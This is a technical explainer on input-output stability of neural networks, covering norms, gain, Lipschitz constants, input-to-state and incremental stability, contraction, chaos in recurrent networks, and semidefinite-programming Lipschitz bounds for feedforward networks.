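# Input-output stability of neural networks: Lipschitz bounds and bounded outputs

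## What does it mean to treat a neural network as an input-output system?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function turns inputs such as images, sound or sensor readings into useful outputs. Input-output stability comes from control theory, the engineering mathematics of systems that change over time under outside influence. It describes a system by the signals that enter and leave it. Its two main questions are whether a limited input can ever produce an unlimited output, and how far the output can move when the input moves a little. Engineers studied both questions for feedback circuits and automatic controllers decades before anyone trained a deep network, and the definitions apply to neural networks with little change.

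Trained networks fail in both ways. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, point out that a model with internal feedback is often unstable even when the physical system that produced its training data is stable. The other failure is better known from image classifiers. Adversarial examples are inputs with a change too small to see or hear that still flips the network's answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe them as the worst-case version of ordinary noise. Such changes take little computation to find, but random noise rarely produces them unless it is large. Random testing can therefore miss them, so a guarantee requires a mathematical proof that covers every input.

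### Signals, norms and causality

A signal is a sequence u(0), u(1), u(2), … in which each u(t) is a vector: one frame of audio, the readings of a robot's sensors, the list of numbers that stands for a word. Write |u(t)| for the Euclidean length of that vector. Measuring the whole signal takes a second choice, since the lengths at different times have to become one number. The ℓ2 norm adds up energy over time,

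‖u‖₂ = √( |u(0)|² + |u(1)|² + |u(2)|² + … ),

and the ℓ∞ norm, ‖u‖∞, is the largest value that |u(t)| reaches at any time. A single click has the same size in both norms. A faint hum that never stops has a small ℓ∞ norm and an infinite ℓ2 norm.

The hum has infinite ℓ2 norm, so a theory restricted to ℓ2 signals excludes it. Willems (1971), in *The Generation of Lyapunov Functions for Input-Output Stable Systems*, complained that finite-energy signals are "destined to become small in the remote future", when the remote future is exactly what stability is about. Truncation solves this problem. Let u_T be the signal that equals u up to time T and is zero afterwards. Each u_T has a finite norm, so one can admit signals like the hum and ask for bounds that hold at every T with the same constants. Willems credits Irwin Sandberg and George Zames, two founders of the field, with introducing truncation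 to stability theory. He worked in continuous time, with integrals in place of the sums used for a neural network.

An input-output system here is a causal map from input sequences to output sequences. A map is causal if any two inputs that agree up to time T give outputs that agree up to time T. A recurrent network that reads a sentence from left to right is causal, but a bidirectional one is not, because its output at the first word depends on the last word.

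A classifier's output could mean its predicted label or the scores from which it picks that label. A bound of the form "small change in, small change out" applies to the scores. As Brau and colleagues note, no classifier that ever changes its prediction can satisfy such a bound on its labels, because the label jumps from one class to another when the input crosses a boundary.

### State and memory

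A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next in a vector x(t), its state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)),
y(t) = g(x(t), u(t)).

The function f updates the state and g computes the output. Manchester and colleagues use a specific family of these systems. At each step, the network computes v = C₁x + D₁₂u, applies a fixed nonlinear activation function σ to each entry of v to get w, and then sets x(t+1) = Ax + B₁w + B₂u. The output is another weighted sum of x, w and u. Setting A and B₂ to zero and B₁ to the identity gives the classical recurrent network, x(t+1) = σ(C₁x + D₁₂u). Leaving out w gives an ordinary linear system.

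Any system in state form is causal, since x(t) depends only on the starting state and on inputs before t. Willems proved the converse, that every causal input-output map has a description in state form. He takes the state at time t to be the whole input history up to t, which holds all the information the output could need. A transformer that stores every earlier token and reads from that store at each step comes close to doing this. So the state form loses no generality, though the state may be very large. Willems also remarks that smoothness conditions on f and g are essential to the idea of a state's size, because without them one could encode any finite number of state variables in a single real number.

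A recurrent network's output depends on its starting state x(0) as well as its input, so the network defines a single input-output map only once x(0) is fixed. If the network is contracting, meaning that trajectories with the same input approach each other exponentially fast wherever they start, the choice of x(0) does not matter in the long run.

A feedforward network passes each input through its layers once and keeps no state, so its output is y(t) = g(u(t)). Control theorists call such a system memoryless.

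### Gain, Lipschitz constant and incremental gain

The gain of a system is the smallest number γ for which some constant b gives

‖y_T‖ ≤ γ ‖u_T‖ + b

for every input u and every time T. The offset b makes room for the effect of the starting state. Biases, the constants that most networks add in each layer, are more awkward. They can make the output nonzero for ever even when the input is zero, and in the ℓ2 norm no finite b covers that. The usual remedy is to subtract the response to the zero input first, which is why Willems assumes from the outset that zero input gives zero output. Control theory has a more permissive definition too. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) let the bound be any suitable function of ‖u_T‖, a gain function, and treat the straight line, with its single number γ, as a special case under the name of finite-gain stability.

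The Lipschitz constant belongs to an ordinary function g from vectors to vectors. It is the smallest L such that

|g(p) − g(q)| ≤ L |p − q|

for all inputs p and q. For a differentiable scalar function of a vector, it is the largest length that the gradient reaches anywhere, provided the domain is convex, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out in their systematic review. The number depends on how one measures distance. Take an image of 784 pixels and change every pixel by 0.1. Measured by the largest single change, the image has moved by 0.1. In Euclidean distance it has moved by 2.8. A Lipschitz constant quoted without its norms is therefore hard to interpret.

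Incremental gain is the same idea applied to whole sequences. Feed two inputs uᵃ and uᵇ to the network from the same starting state and compare the outputs. The incremental ℓ2 gain is the smallest γ such that

Σ |yᵃ(t) − yᵇ(t)|² ≤ γ² Σ |uᵃ(t) − uᵇ(t)|²,

with both sums running from 0 to T, for every pair of inputs and every T. Replacing each sum of squares by a maximum over time, and γ² by γ, gives the ℓ∞ version. The paper on the software package *RobustNeuralNetworks.jl* (2023) explains the number in practical terms: with a small γ, small input changes lead to small output changes, while with a large γ the output might change significantly. The "might" is deserved. The constant describes the worst pair of inputs, and most pairs can be far milder.

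Gain compares each input with the zero input, while incremental gain compares every pair of inputs. If zero input gives zero output, one can choose uᵇ = 0 in the definition of incremental gain, so the gain never exceeds the incremental gain, though it can be much smaller. For example, the memoryless system y = u·sin(u) never outputs anything larger in magnitude than its input, so its gain is 1, but its slope is unbounded, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite. The two gains are guaranteed to be equal only for linear systems.

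For a feedforward network, the incremental gain over sequences equals the Lipschitz constant L of the function g. The gain is at most L because the squared output difference at each time t is at most L² times the squared input difference, and summing over t preserves the inequality. It is at least L because we can choose two vectors p and q whose ratio of output difference to input difference is arbitrarily close to L, then build two sequences that are identical except at one time, where the first contains p and the second q. These sequences have the same ratio as the vectors. The same argument works for ℓ∞, with maxima in place of sums. Results in the machine-learning literature about the Lipschitz constants of static networks are therefore also results about the incremental gain of input-output systems.

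### A filter worked by hand

Memory changes the picture, and a system with one state variable is enough to see how. Consider

y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) + u(t),

starting from rest. In state form, x(t) is the previous output. Feed in a single pulse of height 1 at time 0 and nothing afterwards. The output is 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, a sequence known as the impulse response, and it sums to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Because the filter is linear, its response to any other input is a sum of delayed and scaled pulses:

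y(t) = u(t) + 0.9 u(t−1) + 0.81 u(t−2) + …

If |u(t)| never exceeds M, then |y(t)| never exceeds 10M, because the impulse response sums to 10. A constant input of 1 produces outputs of 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, which approach 10, so no smaller factor works and the ℓ∞ gain is 10.

The output is a sum of copies of u, the k-th delayed by k steps and multiplied by 0.9ᵏ. The ℓ2 norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, and the factors 0.9ᵏ add up to 10, so ‖y‖₂ ≤ 10 ‖u‖₂. An input that stays at 1 for 100 steps and then stops gives a ratio ‖y‖₂/‖u‖₂ of about 9.5, and 1,000 steps give about 9.95. Longer inputs of this kind get closer to 10, so the ℓ2 gain is also 10. Few inputs come near it, and the single pulse gives a ratio of only 2.3.

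Because the filter is linear, the difference between two outputs is its response to the difference between the two inputs, so the incremental gain is also 10. This amplification accumulates over many steps, since each step only shrinks the old output and adds the new input unchanged. Replacing 0.9 with 0.99 raises the gain to 100. Replacing it with 1 turns the filter into a running total. Its gain is then finite over any fixed time T, but no single γ works for every T.

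The two norms give the same gain in this example because every term of the impulse response is positive. The gains differ for the filter y(t) = u(t) + u(t−1) − u(t−2), which has an ℓ∞ gain of 3, the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, and an ℓ2 gain of √5, about 2.24.

If the filter starts from a nonzero earlier output y(−1), the output gains an extra term 0.9ᵗ⁺¹ y(−1), which fades over time. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* gives the continuous-time counterpart for any stable linear system. The size of the state is at most a fading multiple of its initial size plus γ times the largest input so far. Here γ comes from an integral over the system's decaying response, just as the filter's factor of 10 came from a sum.

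### Matrices and activations

A network layer usually consists of a matrix multiplication, a bias and an activation. The bias doesn't affect the Lipschitz constant, because W p + b and W q + b differ by W(p − q). So the Lipschitz constant of the linear part is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This is the spectral norm ‖W‖, which equals the largest singular value of W, or the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. W turns the sphere of unit vectors into an ellipsoid (possibly a flattened one), and ‖W‖ is the length of its longest half-axis.

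The spectral norm differs from the spectral radius, which is the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue of a square matrix. The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0), which Manchester and colleagues use to make a different point, has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0, so a linear system that applies it at every step decays to zero. Its spectral norm is about 2.06, so the first application can more than double a vector's length before the vector starts to shrink. The spectral norm is the relevant number for a feedforward layer, which acts once, but both numbers matter for a recurrent network. A bound based only on the norm of each step would wrongly suggest that this system could grow without limit.

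An activation acts on one number at a time. It is slope-restricted to [0, 1] if, for any two different inputs, the change in output divided by the change in input lies between 0 and 1. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has this property, and so does tanh. The sigmoid s(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) has slope s(1 − s), which peaks at 1/4 when s = 1/2, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/4. Luo and colleagues corrected an earlier paper that had put this constant at 1. Because layer constants multiply, overestimating by a factor of 4 in each of three layers makes the combined bound 64 times too large.

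| Activation | Smallest slope | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 |
| tanh | approaches 0 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | approaches 0 | 1/4 |
| Swish | about −0.10 | about 1.10 |
| GELU | about −0.13 | about 1.13 |

ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid and tanh satisfy the [0, 1] restriction, possibly after rescaling. Manchester and colleagues, who list these four, wrote in 2021 that all widely used activations do, but the smooth relatives of ReLU in the last two rows of the table do not. Luo and colleagues put their Lipschitz constants at about 1.1 and 1.13, and the symmetry of their slope curves implies that their minimum slopes are negative. Rescaling can lower the maximum slope to 1, but the minimum stays negative, so a bound for such a network has to use a wider interval.

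Slope restriction carries more information than a Lipschitz constant of 1. The absolute-value function also has constant 1, but its slope reaches −1. If Δv is a change in the input of a slope-restricted activation and Δw the resulting change in its output, then

Δw (Δv − Δw) ≥ 0,

because Δw is some fraction s of Δv with s between 0 and 1, and the left side is s(1 − s)(Δv)². This inequality is quadratic and holds for each neuron separately. Those two features let an optimisation program reason about thousands of neurons together, where a bare Lipschitz constant would treat each layer as an opaque stretch factor.

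### Where the input-output view came from

The inequality that defines the Lipschitz constant is older than control theory. Rudolf Lipschitz wrote a version of it in 1864, in a study of Fourier series. About a decade later, as Brau and colleagues recount, he used it to determine when a differential equation has exactly one solution.

The input-output theory of stability took shape a century after that. Sandberg (1964), in *A Condition for the L∞-Stability of Feedback Systems*, started from a definition already common among control engineers, now called bounded-input bounded-output stability, in which a feedback system is stable if every bounded input produces a bounded output, whatever the initial state. In *Some Stability Results Related to Those of V. M. Popov* (1965), Sandberg referred to his recent study of the input-output properties of a large class of nonlinear, time-varying systems.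 Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, argued that one could often judge a feedback loop from gross features of its parts, related to how much they amplify and delay signals, without assuming linearity. His first theorem, an early form of the small-gain theorem, states that a loop is bounded if its open-loop gain is less than one. He then proved matching results for continuity in place of boundedness, so the theory covered sensitivity to small changes almost from the start.

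Willems connected this work with Aleksandr Lyapunov's older approach, which proves stability by finding an energy-like function of the state that always decreases. In his 1971 paper, Willems thought the input-output approach gave more powerful and general results but lacked, for example, a way to estimate which starting states lead back to equilibrium. His 1972 theory of dissipative systems joined the two approaches through the storage function, a function of the state that can rise by no more than the input supplies. The certificates that researchers now compute for recurrent networks are such storage functions.

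In 1989 Eduardo Sontag introduced input-to-state stability, which bounds the state by a function of its initial value that decays over time, plus a function of the largest input. Sontag thought a notion of stability should survive a nonlinear change of variables. A bound with a constant gain does not, because the change of variables makes the gain nonlinear, so he allowed nonlinear gains from the beginning. He also asked only whether a gain exists, whereas researchers studying neural networks have mostly gone back to seeking its value.

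Adversarial examples motivated treating neural networks as input-output systems. Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found these examples in image classifiers and looked for an explanation in the layers. They observed that a ReLU layer can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most the spectral norm of its weights, so the product of the layers' bounds limits the sensitivity of the whole network. For a well-known image classifier of the time, they computed upper bounds between 2.75 and 11 for its eight weight layers, which multiply to roughly 790,000. They noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist. The calculation uses ideas already familiar from Zames's work, though the paper does not refer to control theory.

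The two literatures have since drawn closer. The 2021 tutorial by Manchester and colleagues treats static and recurrent networks with one set of tools from robust control. *Neural Networks in the Loop* (Manchester, Wang and Barbara, 2026), published in the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*, extends this approach to networks with built-in guarantees and to their use in controllers and state estimators. On the machine-learning side, Luo and colleagues cover how to estimate, penalise and certify Lipschitz constants, including those of attention layers. Brau and colleagues concentrate on classifiers whose Lipschitz constant the designer fixes in advance. Writing for signal-processing readers, they also describe this constant as a "worst-case gain", the control engineer's term for it.

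## Why is a bounded output not enough?

A recurrent network that passes its state through tanh has a bounded output whatever its weights are. The update is x(t+1) = tanh(Wx(t) + Uu(t) + b), and every entry lies between −1 and 1. With n neurons, the state therefore has norm less than √n, and an output Cx(t) has norm at most ‖C‖√n. A sigmoid keeps each entry between 0 and 1, so the same argument applies. These limits hold even if the input grows without bound. The network is therefore bounded-input bounded-output (BIBO) stable before training, and it stays so even if training goes badly wrong.

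A ReLU recurrence can turn a bounded input into an unbounded state because ReLU is unbounded above. For example, a single neuron with state x and input u can follow the update x⁺ = max(0, 2x + u), where x⁺ is the next state. Starting from x = 0, one input pulse of height 1 produces the states 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which pass a billion at step 31. With a recurrent weight of 1 instead of 2, a constant input of 1 raises the state by 1 at every step, without limit. A weight a between 0 and 1 keeps the state below M/(1 − a) for inputs no larger than M. BIBO stability therefore depends on the weights of a ReLU recurrence, whereas a tanh recurrence is BIBO stable for any weights because tanh is bounded.

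### Two neurons with the same bound

Take x⁺ = tanh(0.5x + u) and run two copies from rest on different inputs. Let Δx and Δu be the differences between their states and inputs. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so

|Δx⁺| ≤ 0.5 |Δx| + |Δu|.

If |Δu| never exceeds d, the largest state difference D satisfies D ≤ 0.5D + d, so D ≤ 2d. The same step with ℓ2 norms in place of maxima also gives a factor of 2. No smaller factor works, since the ratio of state difference to input difference can be arbitrarily close to 2. For example, a constant input of 0.01 brings the state to 0.019995, while a copy without input stays at 0. This ratio is 1.9995, and it approaches 2 as the constant shrinks toward zero. The incremental gain is therefore exactly 2. Only small signals approach this gain, because tanh is steepest at zero. Constant inputs of 1 and 0 lead to states only 0.90 apart.

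With the recurrent weight raised to 2, the state of the neuron x⁺ = tanh(2x + u) still stays between −1 and 1, but without input it has three resting states, the solutions of x = tanh(2x): 0, about +0.96 and about −0.96. Near 0, each step roughly doubles a deviation. Near ±0.96, tanh is so flat that each step cuts a deviation to about a sixth. If two copies start at 0 and one receives a single pulse of +δ and the other a single pulse of −δ, with no further input, they settle at about +0.96 and −0.96. For δ = 10⁻⁶ this takes about 20 steps. The difference of about 1.9 then remains forever, however small δ is, so the incremental gain is infinite.

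Both neurons satisfy |x| < 1, so a definition that distinguishes them has to cover what happens to past influences over time or how pairs of trajectories behave.

### Finite gain and input-to-state stability

Finite-gain stability means that the gain bound from the previous section holds for some finite γ and b. In the ℓ∞ norm it implies BIBO stability, but the converse is false, since the memoryless system y = u² is BIBO stable and has no finite gain. A tanh network satisfies the ℓ∞ version as trivially as it satisfies BIBO stability, because the bound always holds with γ = 0 and a large enough b. The ℓ2 version is stricter, and the neuron with weight 2 fails it. A single pulse has finite energy, but after it the neuron's output stays near 0.96 forever and so has infinite energy, which no finite γ and b can bound.

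Input-to-state stability (ISS) asks for two things: the effect of the starting state must fade, and the remaining state must be small when the input is small. Its definition uses three classes of comparison function:

- A function is of class K if it is continuous, zero at zero and strictly increasing.
- It is of class K∞ if it also grows without limit.
- A function β(s, t) is of class KL if it is of class K in s for each fixed t and decreases to zero as t grows for each fixed s > 0.

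A system is ISS if there are a β of class KL and a γ of class K∞ such that

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(max |u(k)| over k < t)

for every starting state, bounded input and time. The filter with factor 0.9 from the previous section satisfies this with β(s, t) = 0.9ᵗ s and γ(s) = 10s. *Relaxed ISS Small-Gain Theorems for Discrete-Time Systems* (2014) reserves the name exponential ISS for systems whose β has this geometric form, Cκᵗs with κ below 1.

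Setting u to zero in the inequality leaves only β, so without input the state must return to zero from any starting point. The neuron with weight 2 does not meet this condition, since it stays at 0.96. *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (De Carli, Previtali and colleagues, 2026) allows for biases by adding a third term to the bound, a function of the size of the bias vector.

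A system can return to zero without input and still not be ISS. Sontag's counterexample in continuous time is a state whose rate of change is −arctan(x) + u. The restoring term never exceeds π/2 in size, so a constant input larger than π/2 drives the state to infinity. A neuron with a residual connection, which adds the old state to the new one, can fail in the same way. The state of x⁺ = x − 0.5 tanh(x) + u decays to zero without input, but a constant input of 1 raises it by at least 0.5 at every step. Such systems lack an asymptotic gain, which is a class K∞ function of the largest input that eventually limits the state from any start. Sontag reports that a continuous-time system is ISS exactly when it has an asymptotic gain and is stable without input.

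ISS implies BIBO stability if the output function g is bounded on bounded sets, but it does not imply a finite gain. For example, the system x⁺ = u² is ISS with γ(s) = s², but u² exceeds any bound of the form a|u| + b when |u| is large enough. If γ is linear, the state does have a finite ℓ∞ gain.

In theory, a change of coordinates can close this gap. Sontag cites a theorem that a continuous-time ISS system has an energy gain of at most 1 in suitably chosen coordinates, except possibly in state spaces of four and five dimensions, where the question was open at the time. *Input-to-State Stability, integral Input-to-State Stability, and L2-Gain Properties* (2014) describes ISS and finite energy gain as qualitatively equivalent in this sense, but warns that the gain functions do not carry over. For a neural network, the warning matters more than the equivalence because the inputs arrive in fixed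 units, such as pixel values or newtons, and a gain of 1 in distorted coordinates does not limit the response to a change of one newton.

### Incremental input-to-state stability

ISS measures every trajectory against zero. Incremental input-to-state stability (δISS) applies the same bound to the difference between any two trajectories:

|xᵃ(t) − xᵇ(t)| ≤ β(|xᵃ(0) − xᵇ(0)|, t) + γ(max |uᵃ(k) − uᵇ(k)| over k < t).

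Bayer, Bürger and Allgöwer (2013), in *Discrete-time Incremental ISS*, state that the δISS systems form a strict subset of the ISS systems. They assume that the zero state stays at zero when the input is zero. Trajectory b can then be the zero trajectory, which turns the δISS inequality into the ISS inequality. *Backstepping controller synthesis and characterizations of incremental stability* (2012) assumes a similar condition for the continuous-time result.

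The condition is necessary. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, give the example x(t+1) = x(t)/2 − t/2 − 1. The distance between any two solutions halves at each step, but the solution that starts from 0 is x(t) = −t, so all solutions tend to −∞.

One more neuron shows why the subset is strict:

x⁺ = min(|u|, 1) · tanh(2x).

Since |tanh| is below 1, |x⁺| ≤ |u|. From the first step on, the state is no larger in magnitude than the latest input, so the neuron is ISS with γ(s) = s. If the input is held at 1, the update becomes x⁺ = tanh(2x), and two copies of the neuron that start at +0.1 and −0.1 end near +0.96 and −0.96. Their inputs are identical, so the γ term in the δISS inequality is zero. The β term decays to zero, so it cannot bound a permanent difference of about 1.9, and the neuron is not δISS. Its input multiplies its old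 state, much as the gates in gated recurrent networks do. De Carli and colleagues found that a real gated architecture is likewise always ISS but δISS only under conditions on its weights.

The example also shows how δISS differs from incremental gain. Incremental gain compares the effects of different inputs from the same starting state. If this neuron starts at exactly 0, it stays there whatever the input, so its incremental gain from rest is 0. δISS also compares different starting states, which matters when the true starting state is unknown.

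### Contraction

A system is contracting if, for any two trajectories with the same input,

|xᵃ(t) − xᵇ(t)| ≤ κ ρᵗ |xᵃ(0) − xᵇ(0)|, with κ ≥ 1 and ρ < 1.

The factor κ allows the distance to grow for a while before it shrinks. The usual technical definition instead requires the linearised system along each trajectory to shrink small displacements, measured in a suitably weighted distance. Tran and colleagues proved that the two definitions are equivalent for discrete-time systems with continuously differentiable updates.

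Contraction compares trajectories that share an input, so the effect of different inputs needs one more assumption: a change of size d in the current input changes the next state by at most L·d. Hanson (2020), in *Universal Approximation of Input-Output Maps and Dynamical Systems by Neural Network Architectures*, gives an argument that covers this case. Replace one input sequence by the other, one time step at a time. The replacement at step k moves the state at step k+1 by at most L·d, and by time t contraction has reduced this to at most κρᵗ⁻ᵏ⁻¹L·d. Adding up all the replacements gives a geometric series:

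|xᵃ(t) − xᵇ(t)| ≤ κLd (1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = κLd/(1 − ρ).

A contracting system of this kind is therefore δISS with a linear γ, and its state has a finite incremental ℓ∞ gain. For x⁺ = tanh(0.5x + u), κ = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.5, so the formula gives 2. Without the assumption about the input, a contracting system can have infinite incremental gain. One example is x⁺ = 0.5x + u², because the slope of u² is unbounded.

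Conversely, δISS does not imply contraction, because convergence may be slower than exponential. Tran and colleagues give the example x⁺ = x/√(x² + 1). Starting from 1, the state takes 99 steps to reach 0.1 and 9,999 to reach 0.01. A tanh neuron with a recurrent weight of exactly 1, x⁺ = tanh(x + u), converges in much the same way. It is δISS, but a constant input of 0.001 moves its resting state from 0 to about 0.144. This is an amplification of 144, and the amplification grows without limit as the input shrinks. Because δISS allows a nonlinear γ, it does not guarantee a finite incremental gain either. The neuron also lacks a finite ℓ2 gain, since the energy of its response to one pulse adds up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no finite sum.

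| Neuron | BIBO | Finite ℓ2 gain | ISS | δISS | Contracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(0.5x + u) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| tanh(x + u) | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| min(\|u\|, 1) · tanh(2x) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| tanh(2x + u) | yes | no | no | no | no |

Boundedness can make convergence imply a stronger form of stability. A system has convergent dynamics if all its trajectories approach a single bounded one. In general, this is weaker than requiring any two trajectories to approach each other within a bound that depends on their initial distance. Tran and colleagues construct a system in the plane where every trajectory converges to the same one, yet two that start a distance π apart can be arbitrarily far apart one step later. They also prove that the two properties are equivalent on a closed, bounded set that no trajectory leaves, provided the update is locally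 Lipschitz. A tanh network always has such a set, the cube in which every coordinate lies between −1 and 1.

### Chaos inside a bounded network

The neuron with weight 2 is sensitive only at the border between its two stable resting states, but larger networks can be sensitive almost everywhere. A bounded system is chaotic if nearby trajectories separate exponentially fast on average and never settle into a repeating pattern. Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, demonstrated chaos in the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates. Gates are multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state the network keeps at each step.

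Laurent and von Brecht built an LSTM with two units, drew its weights at random, rounded them to whole numbers and gave it no input. Its state is bounded because the output part lies between −1 and 1, which keeps the forget gate below some fixed number less than 1 and so limits the memory cell. They then made 100,000 copies of one starting state, randomly changing each component by at most 10⁻⁷. After 200 steps the copies had spread over essentially the whole attractor, the fractal set to which most trajectories converge. Two trajectories that began 10⁻⁷ apart on the attractor diverged strongly after about 50 steps. If the difference reaches the order of 1 by then, it has grown by an average of nearly 40 per cent per step.

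Hand-picked random weights might not be representative of trained networks, so the test was repeated with a 228-unit LSTM trained to predict words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Without input, two trajectories that began almost together again separated and wandered irregularly. With real text as input, two trajectories that began far apart came together after about 70 steps. Each result comes from one pair of trajectories, so the experiment shows that a trained network can behave in both ways, but not how often it does.

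The same weights thus gave convergence under one input and chaos under another. δISS requires convergence under every admissible input, so this LSTM is not δISS if zero input is admissible. Tests on ordinary text would not have revealed this failure. It could appear when a sensor drops out or an input barely affects the state. Rounding errors could then determine the output, even though it would stay within its usual range.

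Chaos does not seem necessary for good next-word prediction. Laurent and von Brecht designed a simpler gated network whose state always decays to zero without input. With 5 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 106.3 on the Penn Treebank test set, compared with 105.1 for an LSTM of the same size. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

### When boundedness is enough, and when forgetting is a defect

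Sometimes boundedness is the property an engineer needs. A motor has a maximum torque, and a controller that ends in a scaled tanh can never command more. A learned simulator that runs for a million steps must not overflow, even if its late predictions are wrong in detail. If the simulated system is chaotic, as the weather is, requiring stronger stability would be a mistake. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) points out that a recurrent network constrained to converge globally to a fixed point or cycle cannot be chaotic. It therefore cannot reproduce the long-run behaviour of a chaotic system. A simulator of a chaotic system should keep its state bounded but let nearby trajectories separate.

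Other uses need trajectories to converge. The correct starting state of a network that models a chemical plant is usually unknown. In *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022) explain that the state of a δISS network eventually depends only on its inputs, which makes estimating the state trivial. One can start the network anywhere, feed it the measured inputs and wait. Bayer and colleagues use δISS to plan under disturbances. ISS confines the disturbed system to a region around zero, whereas δISS confines it to one around the planned trajectory, which is more useful when the plan leads far from zero.

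The drawback is that a δISS network cannot keep a permanent memory of an input. Suppose two copies of the network receive input sequences that differ only at time 0. From time 1 on, their inputs are the same, so the δISS bound, restarted at time 1, has no input term, and the difference between their states fades to zero. Hanson proves a related result for incrementally stable systems whose β has a finite sum over time. Under mild conditions on the system, a long enough window of recent inputs determines the output to any chosen accuracy. In the neuron with weight 0.5, each step at least halves an old difference, so ten steps cut it to less than a thousandth of its original size.

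Some tasks have no such window. A network that must report whether someone last locked or unlocked a door, however long ago, needs at least two states that persist under the same later input. The neuron x⁺ = tanh(2x + u) can do this. A pulse of −2 switches it from +0.96 to −0.96. Between pulses, no sequence of inputs smaller than 0.53 in magnitude can bring a state of +0.96 below 0.7. The incremental gain is infinite because pairs of trajectories can separate near 0, but the memory is robust because a settled neuron is far from 0. The neuron min(|u|, 1) · tanh(2x) can also hold a bit, but only while |u| stays well above 0.5.

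A network can use a slowly fading state for tasks that need long but not permanent memory. Laurent and von Brecht trained a two-layer version of their network, then cut off its input. The slowest units in the first layer retained information for about 10 to 20 steps, and those in the second layer for about 100.

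## How is a Lipschitz bound derived for a feedforward network?

A feedforward network is a composition of simple maps, and Lipschitz constants multiply under composition. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L_f and g has Lipschitz constant L_g. Then for any inputs p and q,

|g(f(p)) − g(f(q))| ≤ L_g |f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L_g L_f |p − q|,

so g applied after f has a constant of at most L_g L_f. Now take a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_N and an activation between each matrix and the next. The biases drop out, and ReLU and tanh have constant 1, so only the spectral norms remain:

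L ≤ ‖W_N‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

This is the product bound. An activation with a different constant β multiplies the bound by β for each hidden layer. Luo and colleagues prove two more rules for networks that branch. If maps f and g have constants L_f and L_g, their sum has a constant of at most L_f + L_g, and the map that stacks their outputs into one longer vector has a constant of at most √(L_f² + L_g²). Together with the product bound, these rules give a bound for any network whose connections form no loop.

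For a single layer, the bound is usually exact. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu et al., 2026) shows that a square layer with generic weights has an input at which every neuron's activation function has its maximum slope, and where the layer stretches some small input change by a factor of ‖W‖. When layers are composed, the product of their bounds can be loose. In the paper's simplest example, y = ReLU(1000x) is followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always zero and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

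The product bound can also differ between sets of weights that compute the same function. For any d > 0, ReLU(dv) = d·ReLU(v), so dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by d and multiplying its outgoing weights by d changes the spectral norms but not the function. Kuang and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large.

### From slope restriction to a matrix condition

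Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so the practical aim is a tighter upper bound. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) obtained one in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* by keeping track of individual neurons. Their method, LipSDP, replaces each activation with a quadratic inequality that it satisfies, then uses a semidefinite program (SDP) to find the best bound that the inequalities together imply.

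Take one hidden layer:

v = W₁x + b₁, w = σ(v), y = W₂w + b₂.

Run the network on two inputs and write Δ for the difference between the two runs. The biases cancel, which leaves Δv = W₁Δx and Δy = W₂Δw. Only the step from Δv to Δw is nonlinear. If the activation is slope-restricted to [0, 1], each neuron i satisfies

Δwᵢ (Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0.

For a general slope interval [α, β] the inequality is (Δwᵢ − αΔvᵢ)(βΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0, and the rest of the argument is the same.

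Now give each neuron a number λᵢ ≥ 0, its multiplier, and add up the weighted inequalities:

S = 2 Σ λᵢ Δwᵢ (Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0.

The factor 2 only makes the final matrix tidier. The aim is to show that |Δy|² ≤ ρ|Δx|² for some number ρ, because √ρ is then a bound on the Lipschitz constant. It is enough to find ρ and multipliers for which

ρ|Δx|² − |Δy|² − S ≥ 0

holds for all vectors Δx and Δw, including pairs that the network could never produce. Every pair that the network does produce has S ≥ 0, so for those pairs ρ|Δx|² − |Δy|² is at least S and therefore not negative.

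Control engineers call this step the S-procedure. It can lose something, since a valid ρ may have no multipliers to certify it. In exchange, the condition no longer mentions the activation at all. Its left side contains only squares and products of the entries of Δx and Δw, so it equals zᵀMz, where z is Δx stacked on top of Δw and

```
M =  |   ρI        −W₁ᵀΛ      |
     |  −ΛW₁    2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂    |
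```

Here Λ is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. The expression zᵀMz is non-negative for every z exactly when M has no negative eigenvalue. The unknowns ρ and λᵢ enter M linearly, so this condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). A standard solver can find the smallest ρ that satisfies it.

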